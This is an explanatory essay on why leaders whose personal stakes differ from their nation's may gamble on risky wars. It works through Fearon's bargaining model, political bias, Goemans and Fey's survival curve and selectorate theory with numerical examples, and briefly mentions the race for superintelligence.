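# Gambling for resurrection: when a leader's personal stakes differ from the nation's, in war and in the race for superintelligence

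## How a leader's interests can differ from the nation's

Political scientists say a leader is gambling for resurrection when he faces removal and chooses a risky policy, despite its poor average outcome, because it gives him some chance of staying in power. Suppose a president is losing a war. The enemy offers peace in return for a border province, but his own supporters will remove him if he accepts. His generals propose one last offensive, with a one in five chance of winning the war and a four in five chance of losing the army and half the country. If losing the province is worth roughly minus 10 to the nation, victory plus 20, and defeat in the offensive minus 50, then the offensive averages minus 36, and the nation should take the peace. But the offensive is the president's only chance of keeping his office, and it succeeds one time in five.

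Economists would call the president an agent and the nation his principal. A principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for others to serve their interests when his own differ from theirs, or when he knows more than they do. In this example the problem comes only from differing interests, since the president will attack even if everyone knows the odds. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) makes the general point that a leader with full information and accurate beliefs may rationally choose a war that his country would refuse, because he wants different things.

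Two features of the choice matter for what follows. The first is variance, which is how widely a policy's possible results spread around their average. The offensive has high variance and the peace has none. A nation can sensibly run a large risk when the average result is good. The second is truncated punishment, a limit on how much worse the leader's own fate can get. The president loses his office whether he gives up a province or half the country, so the larger loss is no worse for him personally. If a rout meant execution and the treaty only retirement, he would have more reason to hesitate before attacking.

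Both features come from gains and losses that fall on the leader but not on the rest of the country. The obvious example is keeping or losing office. A leader may also gain glory, power and a share of the spoils, or face exile, prison or death. A ruler racing to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of intellectual work) would have personal stakes too.

### Why war is a puzzle when a nation acts as one person

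If leaders had no private stakes and each nation chose as a single rational person would, it would be hard to explain why wars happen. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard statement of this problem. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy things, so both would gain by agreeing on roughly the division the war would produce and keeping what it would have destroyed.

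In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, less $20). Neither will settle for less than that, but any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

Let p be the probability that state A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the two sides' combined costs of war.

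States sometimes avoid war by making concessions. In 238 BC, Carthage handed over Sardinia and 1,200 talents to avoid a war with Rome (Baliga and Sjöström, *Causes of War*, 2024).

The argument assumes that there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that the prize can be divided or money can make up the difference, and that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is demanding, and concludes that war between rational states has two main explanations. Either the sides hide their strength or resolve and have reason to bluff about it, or they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. He gives less weight to a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided. Before the Franco-Prussian war, for example, the powers quarrelled over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates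 could have taken turns, and only domestic convention ruled that out.

Fearon's model deliberately leaves out domestic politics. His opening list of explanations for war includes leaders who enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. In a footnote he calls such mechanisms "very important empirically", but he then sets them aside. Much of the later work keeps this simplification. Baliga and Sjöström build their main models on two unitary actors, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to states racing towards superintelligence. Jackson and Morelli, however, include the leader's separate interests in their survey as a cause of war in its own right.

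### How private stakes narrow the range

In the $100 example, A's leader may want something from the war that no treaty can give him, such as glory. If he values the glory as much as $15 of his nation's money, he turns down any settlement that gives A less than $45, while B will still concede up to $70. The range of settlements both would accept shrinks from $40 to $25, and it shrinks to nothing when the glory is worth $40 to him, which is the two sides' combined cost of fighting. A settlement saves both sides that cost, and B can pass its own saving on to A, so a deal is impossible only if the leader's private gain exceeds the combined cost. A smaller gain raises the minimum he will accept but still leaves room for a deal.

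Escaping the costs of war has a weaker effect. If A's leader feels none of the $20 cost, he holds out for $50, but B will still concede up to $70. If B's leader feels no cost either, the only split both will accept is fifty-fifty, which each finds exactly as good as fighting. Any aversion to risk then widens the range again. Fearon notes that even leaders who bear none of the costs will find settlements they prefer to war, provided both are risk-averse. The familiar complaint that leaders start wars because others do the dying therefore explains why such a leader drives a hard bargain, but not why bargaining fails altogether.

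That further reason may be that the leader escapes more than the cost of the fighting. Defeat also costs territory and wealth, and a ruler may feel little of that loss either. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, count both kinds of loss and set them against the leader's gains in a single ratio, which they call political bias:

B = a′ / a

Here a is the fraction of the country's wealth that the leader controls, and so has at risk, and a′ is the fraction of the spoils of war that would go to him. A ruler who holds 5% of the wealth and would take 15% of the spoils has a bias of 3. So does one who holds 1% and would take 3%, because the bias depends only on the ratio of a′ to a. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses as the nation as a whole would. Jackson and Morelli also count the power or recognition that a victory brings as spoils.

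In their model a war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth whoever wins, and the winner takes a further fraction G of the loser's wealth. Consider a country with wealth w that faces a rival with wealth v and would win with probability p. Without a deal, its leader wants war when

B × p × G × v > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w

The left side is the expected spoils multiplied by the leader's bias. The right side is the expected loss, made up of the cost of fighting, which is certain, and what the enemy takes if the leader loses the war.

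In their numerical example, both countries have wealth of 100 and even odds of winning, with C at 0.1 and G at 0.4. The expected spoils are 20 and the expected loss is 30, so war costs each nation 10 on average. An unbiased leader would not attack. A leader wants to attack once his bias exceeds 1.5, because 1.5 times the expected spoils of 20 equals the expected loss of 30.

A leader who wants war may still not get one, because the rival can pay to avoid it. An unbiased rival also expects to lose 10 by fighting, so it will pay up to 10 for peace. The attacking leader takes the same share of a payment as he would of the spoils, so the smallest payment he will accept is 20 − 30/B. The table applies this formula to four leaders, the last of which extends Jackson and Morelli's own figures.

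| Leader's bias | Expected spoils as he weighs them | Expected loss | Least payment he accepts | Result against an unbiased rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | none needed | peace |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 5 | peace, at a price |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 10 | peace, at the rival's limit |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 12.5 | war |

The nation is the same in every row, but its leader keeps the peace with a bias of 1 and goes to war with a bias of 4. That war leaves the country 10 worse off on average, even though the rival would have paid 10 to prevent it.

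In this model, two unbiased leaders never fight if one can pay the other and the recipient can commit to the deal. If the recipient can't commit, even unbiased leaders may go to war, depending on how much wealth affects who wins. Jackson and Morelli offer the first result as one explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, on the hypothesis that democratic leaders are less biased. That is plausible, and Garfinkel (2010), in *Political Institutions and War Initiation*, similarly reasons that ruling elites in non-democracies enjoy more of the net benefits of a war of conquest. But the hypothesis is a premise of Jackson and Morelli's argument, and the model doesn't establish it.

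A biased leader can sometimes benefit his country. In the row for a bias of 3, the nation collects 10 without going to war. Citizens may therefore want a leader more hawkish than themselves, much as a mild person might hire an aggressive lawyer. This backfires when both countries do it, because two leaders with a bias of 3 cannot reach any settlement. It also backfires when circumstances change after the leader is chosen. If the spoils turn out to be 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%, the leader who would have extracted a payment goes to war.

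### Three sources of divergence

A leader's interests can differ from the nation's because he takes more of the gains, bears less of the losses, or is near a threshold where a slightly better result would save him. The political bias ratio combines the first two, but they are worth separating because they have different causes and might have different remedies.

A leader may take more of the gains from war than the average citizen, as when a ruler keeps the spoils or a general's power grows with every campaign. He may also bear less of the losses, as in the model in Ashworth and Ramsay's *The accountability of politicians in international crises* (2022). A citizen gets the nation's share of whatever is in dispute, minus the cost of war if there is one. The leader gets the same share, minus only a fraction γ of that cost, plus the value of his office if he keeps it. When γ is 1, he bears the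 same cost of war as the average citizen. Compulsory military service should raise γ, at least for leaders with children of fighting age, and a volunteer army may lower it.

A leader's interests can differ from the nation's even when he faces no threat of removal. A king who is certain to keep his throne until he dies can still want a war for the glory of it and send other people's sons to fight. Strictly speaking, he is not gambling for resurrection, because he is in no danger of losing power.

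A cliff, meaning a result below which the leader loses office, can lead him to gamble even without bias. Suppose a leader keeps his office only if his nation gets at least 50 out of 100 from a dispute, and on the present course it will get 40. He can instead take a gamble with equal chances of 60 and 10. The gamble lowers the nation's expected result from 40 to 35 but raises his chance of staying in office from zero to one half. Even if he shares in gains and losses exactly as the nation does, he will take the gamble if that chance of staying in office is worth more to him than his share of the expected loss of 5.

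Now suppose the leader is safer, with a present course that yields 60 and an alternative that offers an even chance of 80 or 40. The average is the same, but he refuses the gamble because it would halve his chance of survival. Fear of losing office can therefore make a leader either more cautious or more willing to gamble. Jackson and Morelli mention the cautious case, in which a politician who expects a lost war to end his career gives extra weight to the losses, and his bias drops below 1. This is right for a leader who would be secure in peace, but the reverse is true of one whom peace would ruin. How close a leader is to losing office depends partly on his winning coalition, the supporters he needs to stay in power.

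Fearon compared a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler who will bet until he has lost both state and regime, and thought that few such people had ever governed, with Hitler a possible exception. Goemans and Fey (2008) reply in *Risky but Rational* that this comparison describes someone who seeks risk whatever his situation. In their formal model of the long shot, the leader seeks risk when results are bad and avoids it when they are good. Both attitudes come from his wish to stay in office rather than from an unusual temperament.

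Citizens restrain a leader who takes too much of the gains, or feels too little of the losses, mainly by threatening to remove him. In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, a leader who does not care about staying in office does not respond to their incentives at all. But when a leader is already losing, the same threat makes a long-shot gamble attractive to him. His supporters might do better if they could promise to keep him after a modest defeat, but Goemans and Fey assume, reasonably, that they cannot commit to that.

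## Why a leader facing removal may prefer a long shot

The president who orders one last offensive would order it even if his whole country knew the odds. Voters usually know much less. In the best-known formal account of such gambles, *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) ask how citizens can control a leader who knows far more than they do about a foreign conflict. They conclude that citizens have to punish failure, and that the punishment gives a failing leader a reason to fight on.

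### Judging a leader by the result

A head of state gets information from intelligence reports and his generals, and he knows how willing he is to fight. In Downs and Rocke's model, as Goemans and Fey describe it, voters cannot tell an adventurous leader from a timid one. An adventurous leader may start wars voters would refuse, and a timid one may avoid wars they would want.

Voters have to judge a leader by whether he won or lost the war. Ideally they would ask whether the war was a good bet given what he knew at the time, but they cannot see what he knew. They cannot trust his account either, because a reckless leader would also claim that the odds had looked good.

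The threat of removal can make a reckless leader fight only when voters would want him to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that victory is worth 10 to the nation and defeat is worth minus 10, so the nation wants war only when the chance of victory is above one half. A reckless leader who values victory at 20 and defeat at minus 10 will fight whenever the chance is above one third. If voters remove any leader who loses, and he values his office at 10, then defeat is worth minus 20 to him. He will now fight only when the chance of victory is above one half, as the voters want.

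Downs and Rocke note that the rule can hurt both voters and well-meaning leaders. Voters lose when they remove an effective leader who did nothing wrong. In the example, suppose half of all leaders are reckless and half share the nation's values, every chance of victory is equally likely, and no rule yet restrains anyone. Then 36% of the leaders who lose a war share the nation's values and made the decision it would have wanted. A well-meaning leader may make the best possible decision in a hard case and still lose his job. He may also become too cautious. With his office at stake, he will fight only when the chance of victory is above two thirds, so he will pass up some wars that the nation would want.

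The paradox is that the threat of removal, which kept the reckless leader from starting a bad war, can also keep a well-meaning leader from ending a war that is going badly. Suppose stopping now means a defeat worth −10 to the nation, while fighting on offers a 30% chance of a victory worth 10 and a 70% chance of a deeper defeat worth −20. Fighting on is worth −11 on average, so a well-informed nation would stop. A leader who shares the nation's values exactly will still continue, because stopping means he is certain to lose an office worth 10 to him. Fighting on gives him a 30% chance of keeping it, which is worth 3 to him on average and outweighs the extra loss of 1 he feels on the nation's behalf.

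Raising the penalty prevents more bad wars but also prolongs more failing ones. Voters might try to avoid this by forgiving leaders who admit failure early, but they cannot see the odds at that stage either. They would end up forgiving a timid leader who abandoned a war he could have won, and a reckless leader could start a bad war knowing that he could quit early and be forgiven.

A leader may also fight on because stopping would look like admitting a mistake. *A Model of Conflict and Leadership* (Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak, 2022) summarises a model by Majumdar and Mukand in which a leader's ability is his skill at picking good policies. Partway through a reform, he receives a private sign that it is failing. Scrapping it would benefit the country but show voters that he had chosen badly, so under some conditions he continues and hopes it will succeed. Voters in this model react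 to the reversal itself, whereas Downs and Rocke's voters react to the lost war.

### Fighting to prove competence

Downs and Rocke's argument explains best why a leader continues a war. Other models try to explain diversionary war, which is a conflict that a leader starts in order to improve his position at home. The usual story is that a foreign enemy makes people rally round the flag and forget their complaints. Richards, Morgan and colleagues (1993), in *Good Times, Bad Times, and the Diversionary Use of Force*, give the leader a tougher audience. Their public wants a competent leader, cannot observe competence directly, and revises its estimate by Bayes' rule as it sees how things turn out at home and abroad. (Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence.)

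A public like this gives little credit for an easy win. Suppose it thinks the leader has a 50% chance of being competent, and will keep him only if that estimate reaches 60%. A competent leader would win an easy operation 95% of the time and an incompetent one 90% of the time, so victory raises the estimate only to 51%. A competent leader would win a hard operation 60% of the time and an incompetent one 20% of the time, so victory raises the estimate to 75% and failure lowers it to 33%.

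If the public reasons correctly, its estimate of the leader still averages 50% across victory and failure. War therefore can't raise the average opinion of a leader in this model. It can only make opinion rise after a victory and fall after a failure, and a leader rated too low to stay in office needs the chance of a rise. Even an incompetent leader who knows his own failings has a one in five chance of staying in office if he orders the hard operation, compared with none if he stays at peace.

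He would do better still with an easy operation that the public believes is hard, because he would win it nine times in ten and get credit for a difficult victory. Richards and her colleagues conclude that a leader can often improve his chances only by changing how difficult the public thinks the operation is. This gives him a motive to exaggerate the enemy's strength. *The Political Economy of Warfare* likewise predicts that leaders who start wars will play up how threatening and despicable the rival country is. It also predicts more wars from dictators, partly because they control more of the media and have stronger incentives to stay in power.

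This kind of gamble can make sense even when a leader has no private information. *War Politics* (Hess and Orphanides, 1995) assumes that voters are rational and know as much as he does. A Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, also titled *War Politics* (2004), explains the reasoning. Voters care about two abilities, managing the economy and making war, and they re-elect a president whose combined abilities beat the challenger's. Without evidence about war, they assume the two candidates are equally good at it. A president with a strong economy therefore wins without fighting, while one with a weak economy is behind and needs a war to have a chance of showing that he is better at it than the challenger.

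In a numerical example, the president's economic record and skill at war are each scored relative to the challenger's. Nobody, including the president, knows his skill at war, but it follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If his economic record scores minus 1, he loses the election in peacetime. A war would reveal his skill, which has a 16% chance of exceeding 1 and saving him. If his record scores plus 1, he wins in peacetime, and a war would only create a 16% chance of losing.

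The voters in this model understand why the leader went to war. They may still keep him if he proves good at it, because the war's losses are already in the past and they are choosing a leader for the next term. Hess and Orphanides also report that the United States started foreign conflicts significantly more often after the onset of a recession in a president's first term than at other times.

The wish to show ability can also lead a leader to bargain hard, even if he has no desire to gamble. Bandyopadhyay and his co-authors model a leader who divides land between his citizens and a group of insurgents. Giving up less land leads to more violence, but an able leader can contain it more easily. Able leaders therefore show their ability by conceding little, and voters re-elect only those who keep enough land. The resulting policy is more hawkish than voters would want from a leader of that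 ability. A leader who likes holding land also finds it easier to keep enough to be re-elected, so voters who do not know his views may mistake his preference for ability.

### A long shot with nothing hidden

All of these models depend on someone lacking information. Goemans and Fey's *Risky but Rational* drops that assumption. In its model, the leader still gambles even though everyone knows the expected result of the conflict, what he is doing, and why.

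Let x be the result of the conflict for the leader's country, from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). The leader answers to a selectorate, meaning everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, with n members. Each member supports him with probability s(x), which rises as the result improves, and he stays in office if at least half of them do. The number of supporters follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For large n a bell curve approximates it well, and Goemans and Fey write the leader's chance of survival as

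u(x) = Φ[√n(s(x) − 1/2)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. When s(x) is one half, the bracket is 0, so he has an even chance.

If n = 200 and s(x) = x, a result of 0.40 means each member supports the leader with probability 0.40. His chance of survival is then about 0.2% at a result of 0.30, 8% at 0.40, 50% at 0.50, 92% at 0.60 and 99.8% at 0.70. These figures form an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat at the bottom because he has so little support that a slightly better result wins back too few people to matter. Around the middle, a small improvement can win him a majority. The curve is almost flat again at the top because he already has more support than he needs.

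Because of this S shape, the leader seeks risk when results are bad and avoids it when they are good. The table compares five choices. The last column replaces √n in the denominator of Goemans and Fey's approximation with the binomial standard deviation, √(n × s(x) × (1 − s(x))). This is smaller than √n, so the S is steeper.

| Choice | Nation's average result | Leader's chance of survival, formula as printed | With the binomial's own standard deviation |
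|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for certain | 0.40 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.55 with probability 8/11, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 55% | 67% |
| 0.55 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.165 | 23% | 28% |
| 0.60 for certain | 0.60 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0.40 or 0.80 with equal probability | 0.60 | 54% | 50% |

By the printed formula, a leader who expects a result of 0.40 multiplies his chance of survival by seven if he takes a gamble with the same average result. Goemans and Fey keep the average fixed for simplicity, but say their results would carry over to gambles that lower it. In the third row, the gamble lowers the nation's average by more than half but still nearly triples the leader's chance of survival. He would take it even if its chance of success were only 11%, which would leave the nation with an average of about 0.06.

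In the last two rows, the same leader is fairly safe at 0.60, and he turns down a 50-50 gamble between 0.40 and 0.80 that would leave the nation's average unchanged.

Goemans and Fey also work out the best gamble available. On the graph, a straight line from the curve's starting point at 0 just touches the upper part of the S at about 0.61. The best gamble for a leader who expects 0.40 is roughly a 65% chance of 0.61 and a 35% chance of 0, which gives him a 62% chance of survival. He aims only for a result good enough to save him, because a greater victory would add little to his chance of survival. Because his punishment is truncated, he accepts the risk of total ruin in return for the best odds of reaching that result. The advantage of gambling shrinks as his expected result improves, and it disappears at about 0.61.

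### How much depends on the assumptions

Goemans and Fey assume that leaders care only about office, though they say that a leader who also cared about the result would behave in much the same way. Whether he would depends on how much the gamble lowers the nation's average result. If the leader in the example also values his country's result, in direct proportion to how good it is, the gamble in the second row is as attractive to him as before, because it leaves the nation's average unchanged. The gamble in the third row raises his chance of survival by 15 percentage points but lowers the nation's average result by 0.235. He refuses it if the difference between the worst and best results for his country matters to him more than about 64% as much as his job does.

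Hess and Orphanides (2001) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts*. In their model, the wish for re-election makes war more frequent after recessions, but a partly benevolent leader who can control the size of a conflict may keep it small. They find that American data from the Cold War are consistent with this. Staying in office cannot be the only motive for starting conflicts, however. *War and the Reelection Motive* (2013), a study of 48 democracies with term limits, finds that leaders in their final terms are more likely to start them than leaders who can still run again.

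The model also treats every kind of removal as equally bad. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that a leader removed after a total defeat may fare much worse than one removed after a moderate setback, in which case the bottom of the S is no longer flat.

Goemans and Fey describe two ways a leader can increase the variance of a war's outcome. A commander can move troops from one part of the front to mass them for a breakthrough elsewhere, which raises both the chance of a breakthrough and the chance that the enemy gets through the gap. Or a leader can try something new, such as an untested weapon or a limited war that might grow into a larger one. Goemans and Fey concede that he will rarely find the mathematically best gamble, but the one in the second row still gives him a 55% chance of survival, compared with 62% for the best. Even if nothing he can do will bring a result above 0.45, an eight in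 nine chance of 0.45 raises his chance of survival from 8% to 21%.

The coin-tossing comparison also rests on a less visible but more important assumption, that members of the selectorate decide independently. Real supporters watch one another and often desert a leader together. If the 200 members move in 50 blocs of four, the printed formula gives the leader a 24% chance of keeping power with a sure 0.40, because luck now plays a larger part in whether he keeps a majority. He still prefers the fair gamble, which gives him a 46% chance, but refuses the bad one, which gives him only 19%. If the formula used the binomial's own standard deviation, he would refuse the bad gamble only if supporters moved in far fewer and larger blocs. Either way, a leader will accept a gamble with a terrible average result only if his chance of survival changes sharply around some particular result. Goemans and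 Fey suspect that a larger selectorate makes a leader bolder when losing and more careful when winning, but they leave the comparison of democracies and autocracies to later research.

The remaining assumption is that supporters cannot commit to sparing a leader after a modest defeat. It holds because they would have no reason to keep such a promise once the defeat had happened. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues find a similar problem with voters, who might do better if they could commit to re-electing every leader regardless of ability, since leaders would then have no need to prove themselves by being tough. Because voters cannot credibly commit to this, they suggest that a leader could instead agree in advance to accept a settlement proposed by a neutral third party, such as the United Nations.

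Supporters may have a simpler remedy in changing leaders before the gamble instead of after it. In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco argues that leaders who are culpable for a war will fight it very differently from leaders who are not. Suppose a successor inherits the losing war in the example, and each member of the selectorate, knowing that he did not start it, supports him with probability x + 0.15. He has about a 76% chance of surviving a result of 0.40. The fair gamble that attracted his predecessor would reduce this to 73%, so he makes peace. The remedy fails when the leader can block his own replacement, or when supporters hold the whole government responsible for the war.

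### When other countries can see the incentive

Smith (1996), in *Diversionary Foreign Policy in Democratic Systems*, pointed out that when troubles at home, such as a weak economy, give a leader a reason to want a crisis, foreign rivals can see that reason and avoid giving him one. They might settle a minor quarrel or postpone a demand until his position improves, so the leader who most wants a fight may have trouble finding one. Smith accepts that troubled leaders have a motive for war, but his argument implies that they will start fewer wars than the motive alone would suggest, which complicates any statistical test.

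Some evidence suggests that rivals do behave this way. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* examines how rivals of the United States acted towards it, and gives qualified support to the idea that likely targets become more cooperative when the American economy is weak. *Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement* (2012) identifies two kinds of country that will not avoid a confrontation, very strong ones and those whose leaders have domestic problems of their own. A strong country has less to fear from a fight, and a leader in trouble at home may want the crisis as much as his opponent does.

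Once a war is under way, the winning side can no longer avoid a crisis. It can only offer the losing leader terms good enough to keep him in office, and Goemans and Fey's bargaining model shows when it will refuse. In the model, one leader makes an offer, and the other accepts it or gambles. Both care only about keeping office.

In another example with 200 members in each selectorate, the losing country expects 0.40 of the prize if the war takes its course. Its people demand a lot from the war, so each member supports the leader with a probability of only 0.8 times the country's share. He therefore needs about 0.62 of the prize for an even chance of keeping his job. His best gamble gives him a 49% chance, so the winning leader would have to offer him almost the full 0.62 to settle. That would leave the winning leader with 0.38 and a 4% chance of keeping his own job. His chance is 48% if he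 lets the losing leader gamble, so he makes no serious offer. Goemans and Fey think that British leaders reasoned this way when they held to harsh terms before Germany's submarine decision of 1917.

Now suppose that the losing country's people are easier to satisfy, and each supports their leader with a probability of 1.2 times the country's share. A settlement that gives the losing leader 0.45 is then enough to stop him gambling. The winning leader keeps 0.55 and has a 74% chance of survival, compared with 56% if he refuses and the other side gambles, so he settles and the war ends.

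The winning leader needs half of the prize for an even chance of survival, while the losing leader needs about 0.62 of it in the first case and 0.42 in the second. No division can save both men when their requirements add to more than 1, as they do in the first case. In Fearon's $100 example, some split always left both sides better off than war, because the nations were bargaining over money. Two leaders bargaining over their own survival may have no such split, even if they agree about who is winning. Goemans and Fey leave the cost of fighting out of their model, but the winning leader in the first case prefers the gamble by a wide enough margin that a moderate cost would not change his choice.

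## Selectorate theory: why autocrats can afford to fail

The leader in Goemans and Fey's model gambles because he would lose office after a poor result. Autocrats lose office after a defeat less often than democrats do, and *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) argues that this makes autocrats less careful about which wars they fight. The argument is part of selectorate theory, which explains a leader's policies by the number of people he has to keep happy. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the same four political scientists, develops the theory at length.

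### How a leader pays for support

Selectorate theory describes every country by the size of its selectorate, S, and the size of its winning coalition, W, which consists of the selectorate members whose support the leader needs. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In an autocracy, it may be the people whose military rank or party membership lets them hope to install or remove leaders, and the winning coalition may be a handful of them.

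Democracies also differ in how much support a leader needs. A president needs about half of the voters to win a two-candidate national vote. A prime minister in a two-party system with single-member constituencies can govern with about a quarter, because his party needs just over half of the votes in just over half of the seats. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides, uses this difference to argue for measuring S and W instead of sorting countries into democracies and autocracies.

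A leader rewards his coalition with private goods, such as state monopolies and kickbacks, which reach only his supporters, and public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, which reach everyone in the country. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) borrows an example from Robert Bates's work on African farm policy. Government boards bought crops for less than the world price, then handed out cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, but the government could limit subsidised fertiliser to its supporters.

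The size of the coalition determines which kind of reward is cheaper. In the same article's example, a leader has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to everyone. He could instead divide the money among his supporters. If he needs 10 of them, each gets $100 and prefers the cash, but if he needs 100, each gets only $10 and prefers the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them.

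Supporters could also desert to a challenger who promises them more, but he may drop them once he is in power. In the model, a leader prefers to rely on members of the selectorate who have an affinity with him, such as friendship or a shared ideology. Everyone knows who has an affinity with the present leader, but nobody learns who has one with the challenger until he takes office. A defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is therefore W/S. If a place brings a private reward worth z per period, a defector gives up an average of (1 − W/S) × z per period once the new leader has settled in.

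With a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000, a defector has a 1% chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition, so he gives up 99% of his expected future private rewards. With a coalition of 100 and a selectorate of 200, he gives up half. When the coalition is small relative to the selectorate, the leader can therefore pay his supporters less than the challenger offers and keep the difference.

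### Why a large coalition makes a leader try harder

A leader at war has to decide how much money to spend on winning and how much to pay his supporters. Suppose victory is worth 5 more than defeat to each citizen, and spending 50 units on the army would raise the chance of victory by 0.4. The extra spending is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to every citizen, including his supporters. If he has 10 supporters, each gives up 5 in private rewards to gain 2, so they would prefer him to keep paying them. If he has 100, each gives up only 0.5 for the same gain, so they want him to spend the money on the war.

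Supporters want the extra effort when

Δp × v > E / W

Here Δp is the increase in the chance of victory, v is the value of victory to each citizen, and E is the money taken from private rewards. In the example, the condition holds when the coalition has more than 25 members. A leader with 10 supporters may care about his country as much as a democratic leader does, but the people who can remove him would rather have the money. If AI let him stay in power with even fewer supporters, spending on victory would take more from each of them, and they would have even less reason to support it.

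Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use this difference to help explain why democracies almost never fight each other. A democracy makes an unattractive target because its leader will put extra resources into the war. When both sides are democracies, each leader faces an enemy who will try hard, and each wants good odds before fighting. Both can believe they have good odds only if at least one of them is mistaken. Unlike Jackson and Morelli's explanation, this one doesn't assume that democratic leaders are less biased, because selectorate theory assumes that all leaders have the same wish to stay in power.

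### Why defeat threatens an autocrat less

Large private rewards also protect a leader who loses a war. Suppose an autocrat and a democrat each have 100 units to share among their supporters. The autocrat has a coalition of 10 from a selectorate of 1,000, and each supporter receives 10 units. The democrat has a coalition of 100 from a selectorate of 200, and each supporter receives 1 unit. Compared with peace, every citizen gains 2.5 units from victory and loses 2.5 from defeat.

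Supporters compare what a leader's rule has brought them with what they would expect from a replacement who keeps the peace. For simplicity, this example ignores any bribe the replacement pays to gain power. After a defeat, the autocrat's supporters still have 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. They would expect only 0.1 from a replacement, a 1% chance of 10, so they keep the autocrat. The democrat's supporters have 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 after a defeat and would expect 0.5 from a replacement, an even chance of 1, so they remove the democrat. The autocrat's supporters would desert him only after a defeat about four times as bad.

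This difference affects which wars each leader will start. Suppose that both leaders personally gain 4 from victory, lose 2 from defeat, and value their office at 10. The autocrat keeps his office whatever happens, so he fights if the chance of victory is above one third. The democrat loses his office only if he loses a war, so in a defeat he loses 12 in all, and he fights only if the chance is above three quarters. Citizens, who would gain as much from victory as they would lose from defeat, want war when the chance is above one half. So the autocrat will start some wars that his citizens don't want, and the democrat will avoid some that his citizens do want.

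Suppose the extra 50 units of spending raise the chance of victory from 40% to 80%. The democrat spends the money and fights with an 80% chance of winning, while the autocrat leaves it with his supporters and fights with a 40% chance. His citizens would have supported the war at 80%, but at 40% they would rather have peace.

The autocrat is safe in office, but he would not fight at odds his nation would refuse unless he also had a political bias, which is 2 in the example. His safety removes a penalty that restrains the democrat. If he stood to lose 4 from defeat, as much as he would gain from victory, he would still fight only when his chance of winning was above one half, as his citizens would wish.

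### The secure ruler and the desperate one

The autocrat in this example accepts poor odds because he is protected from the consequences of defeat, whereas a leader gambling for resurrection accepts them because he will lose office unless he wins. The table adds a desperate leader of this kind, with the same personal stakes as the other two.

| Leader | Office if he keeps the peace | Office after victory | Office after defeat | Lowest chance of victory he accepts |
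|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated autocrat | kept | kept | kept | 33% |
| Secure democrat | kept | kept | lost | 75% |
| Desperate leader | lost | kept | lost | 12.5% |

The desperate leader, who could govern either kind of country, accepts far worse odds than the insulated autocrat. The autocrat would demand a 75% chance of victory instead of 33% if his supporters began to remove leaders who lost wars. The same threat would not affect the desperate leader, who already expects to lose office if defeated. He would become more cautious only if he could keep office without fighting.

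A reckless war is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. To tell them apart, a historian needs to know whether the ruler thought he was safe before the war and whether he expected to survive losing it.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors make an exception for an autocrat who realises during a war that his chances of keeping power are materially worse than he had believed at the start. Such a ruler would have the desperate leader's reasons to fight on, even if he had started the war feeling secure. They expect this to happen relatively seldom, because most autocrats can survive a defeat.

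### When supporters or enemies threaten the ruler

The theory assumes that loyal supporters are sure to keep their places. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, objects that many autocrats have purged their own supporters, including Stalin, Mao, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein. If insiders are as unsure of their future under the present ruler as they would be under a challenger, loyalty gives them no advantage, and the ruler has to match the challenger's best offer.

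In Zeilberger's numerical example, the ruler needs 300 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000. If their places are safe under him, he can keep about a fifth of the state's revenue for himself. If they are as unsure of their places under him as under the challenger, he has to spend all of it to stay in power. Zeilberger treats these cases as extremes and places most real autocracies between them.

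In the war example, the autocrat could purge many of his supporters and still be safe after an ordinary defeat. An insider's expected payoff after a defeat is his reward of 10 times his chance of keeping his place, minus the 2.5 he lost from the war. He still does better under the present ruler than under a replacement unless that chance falls below 26%. Real purges may even make a ruler safer, because frightened insiders find it hard to trust one another enough to plan a coup. Zeilberger's insiders don't face that difficulty, since each just chooses the better of two offers.

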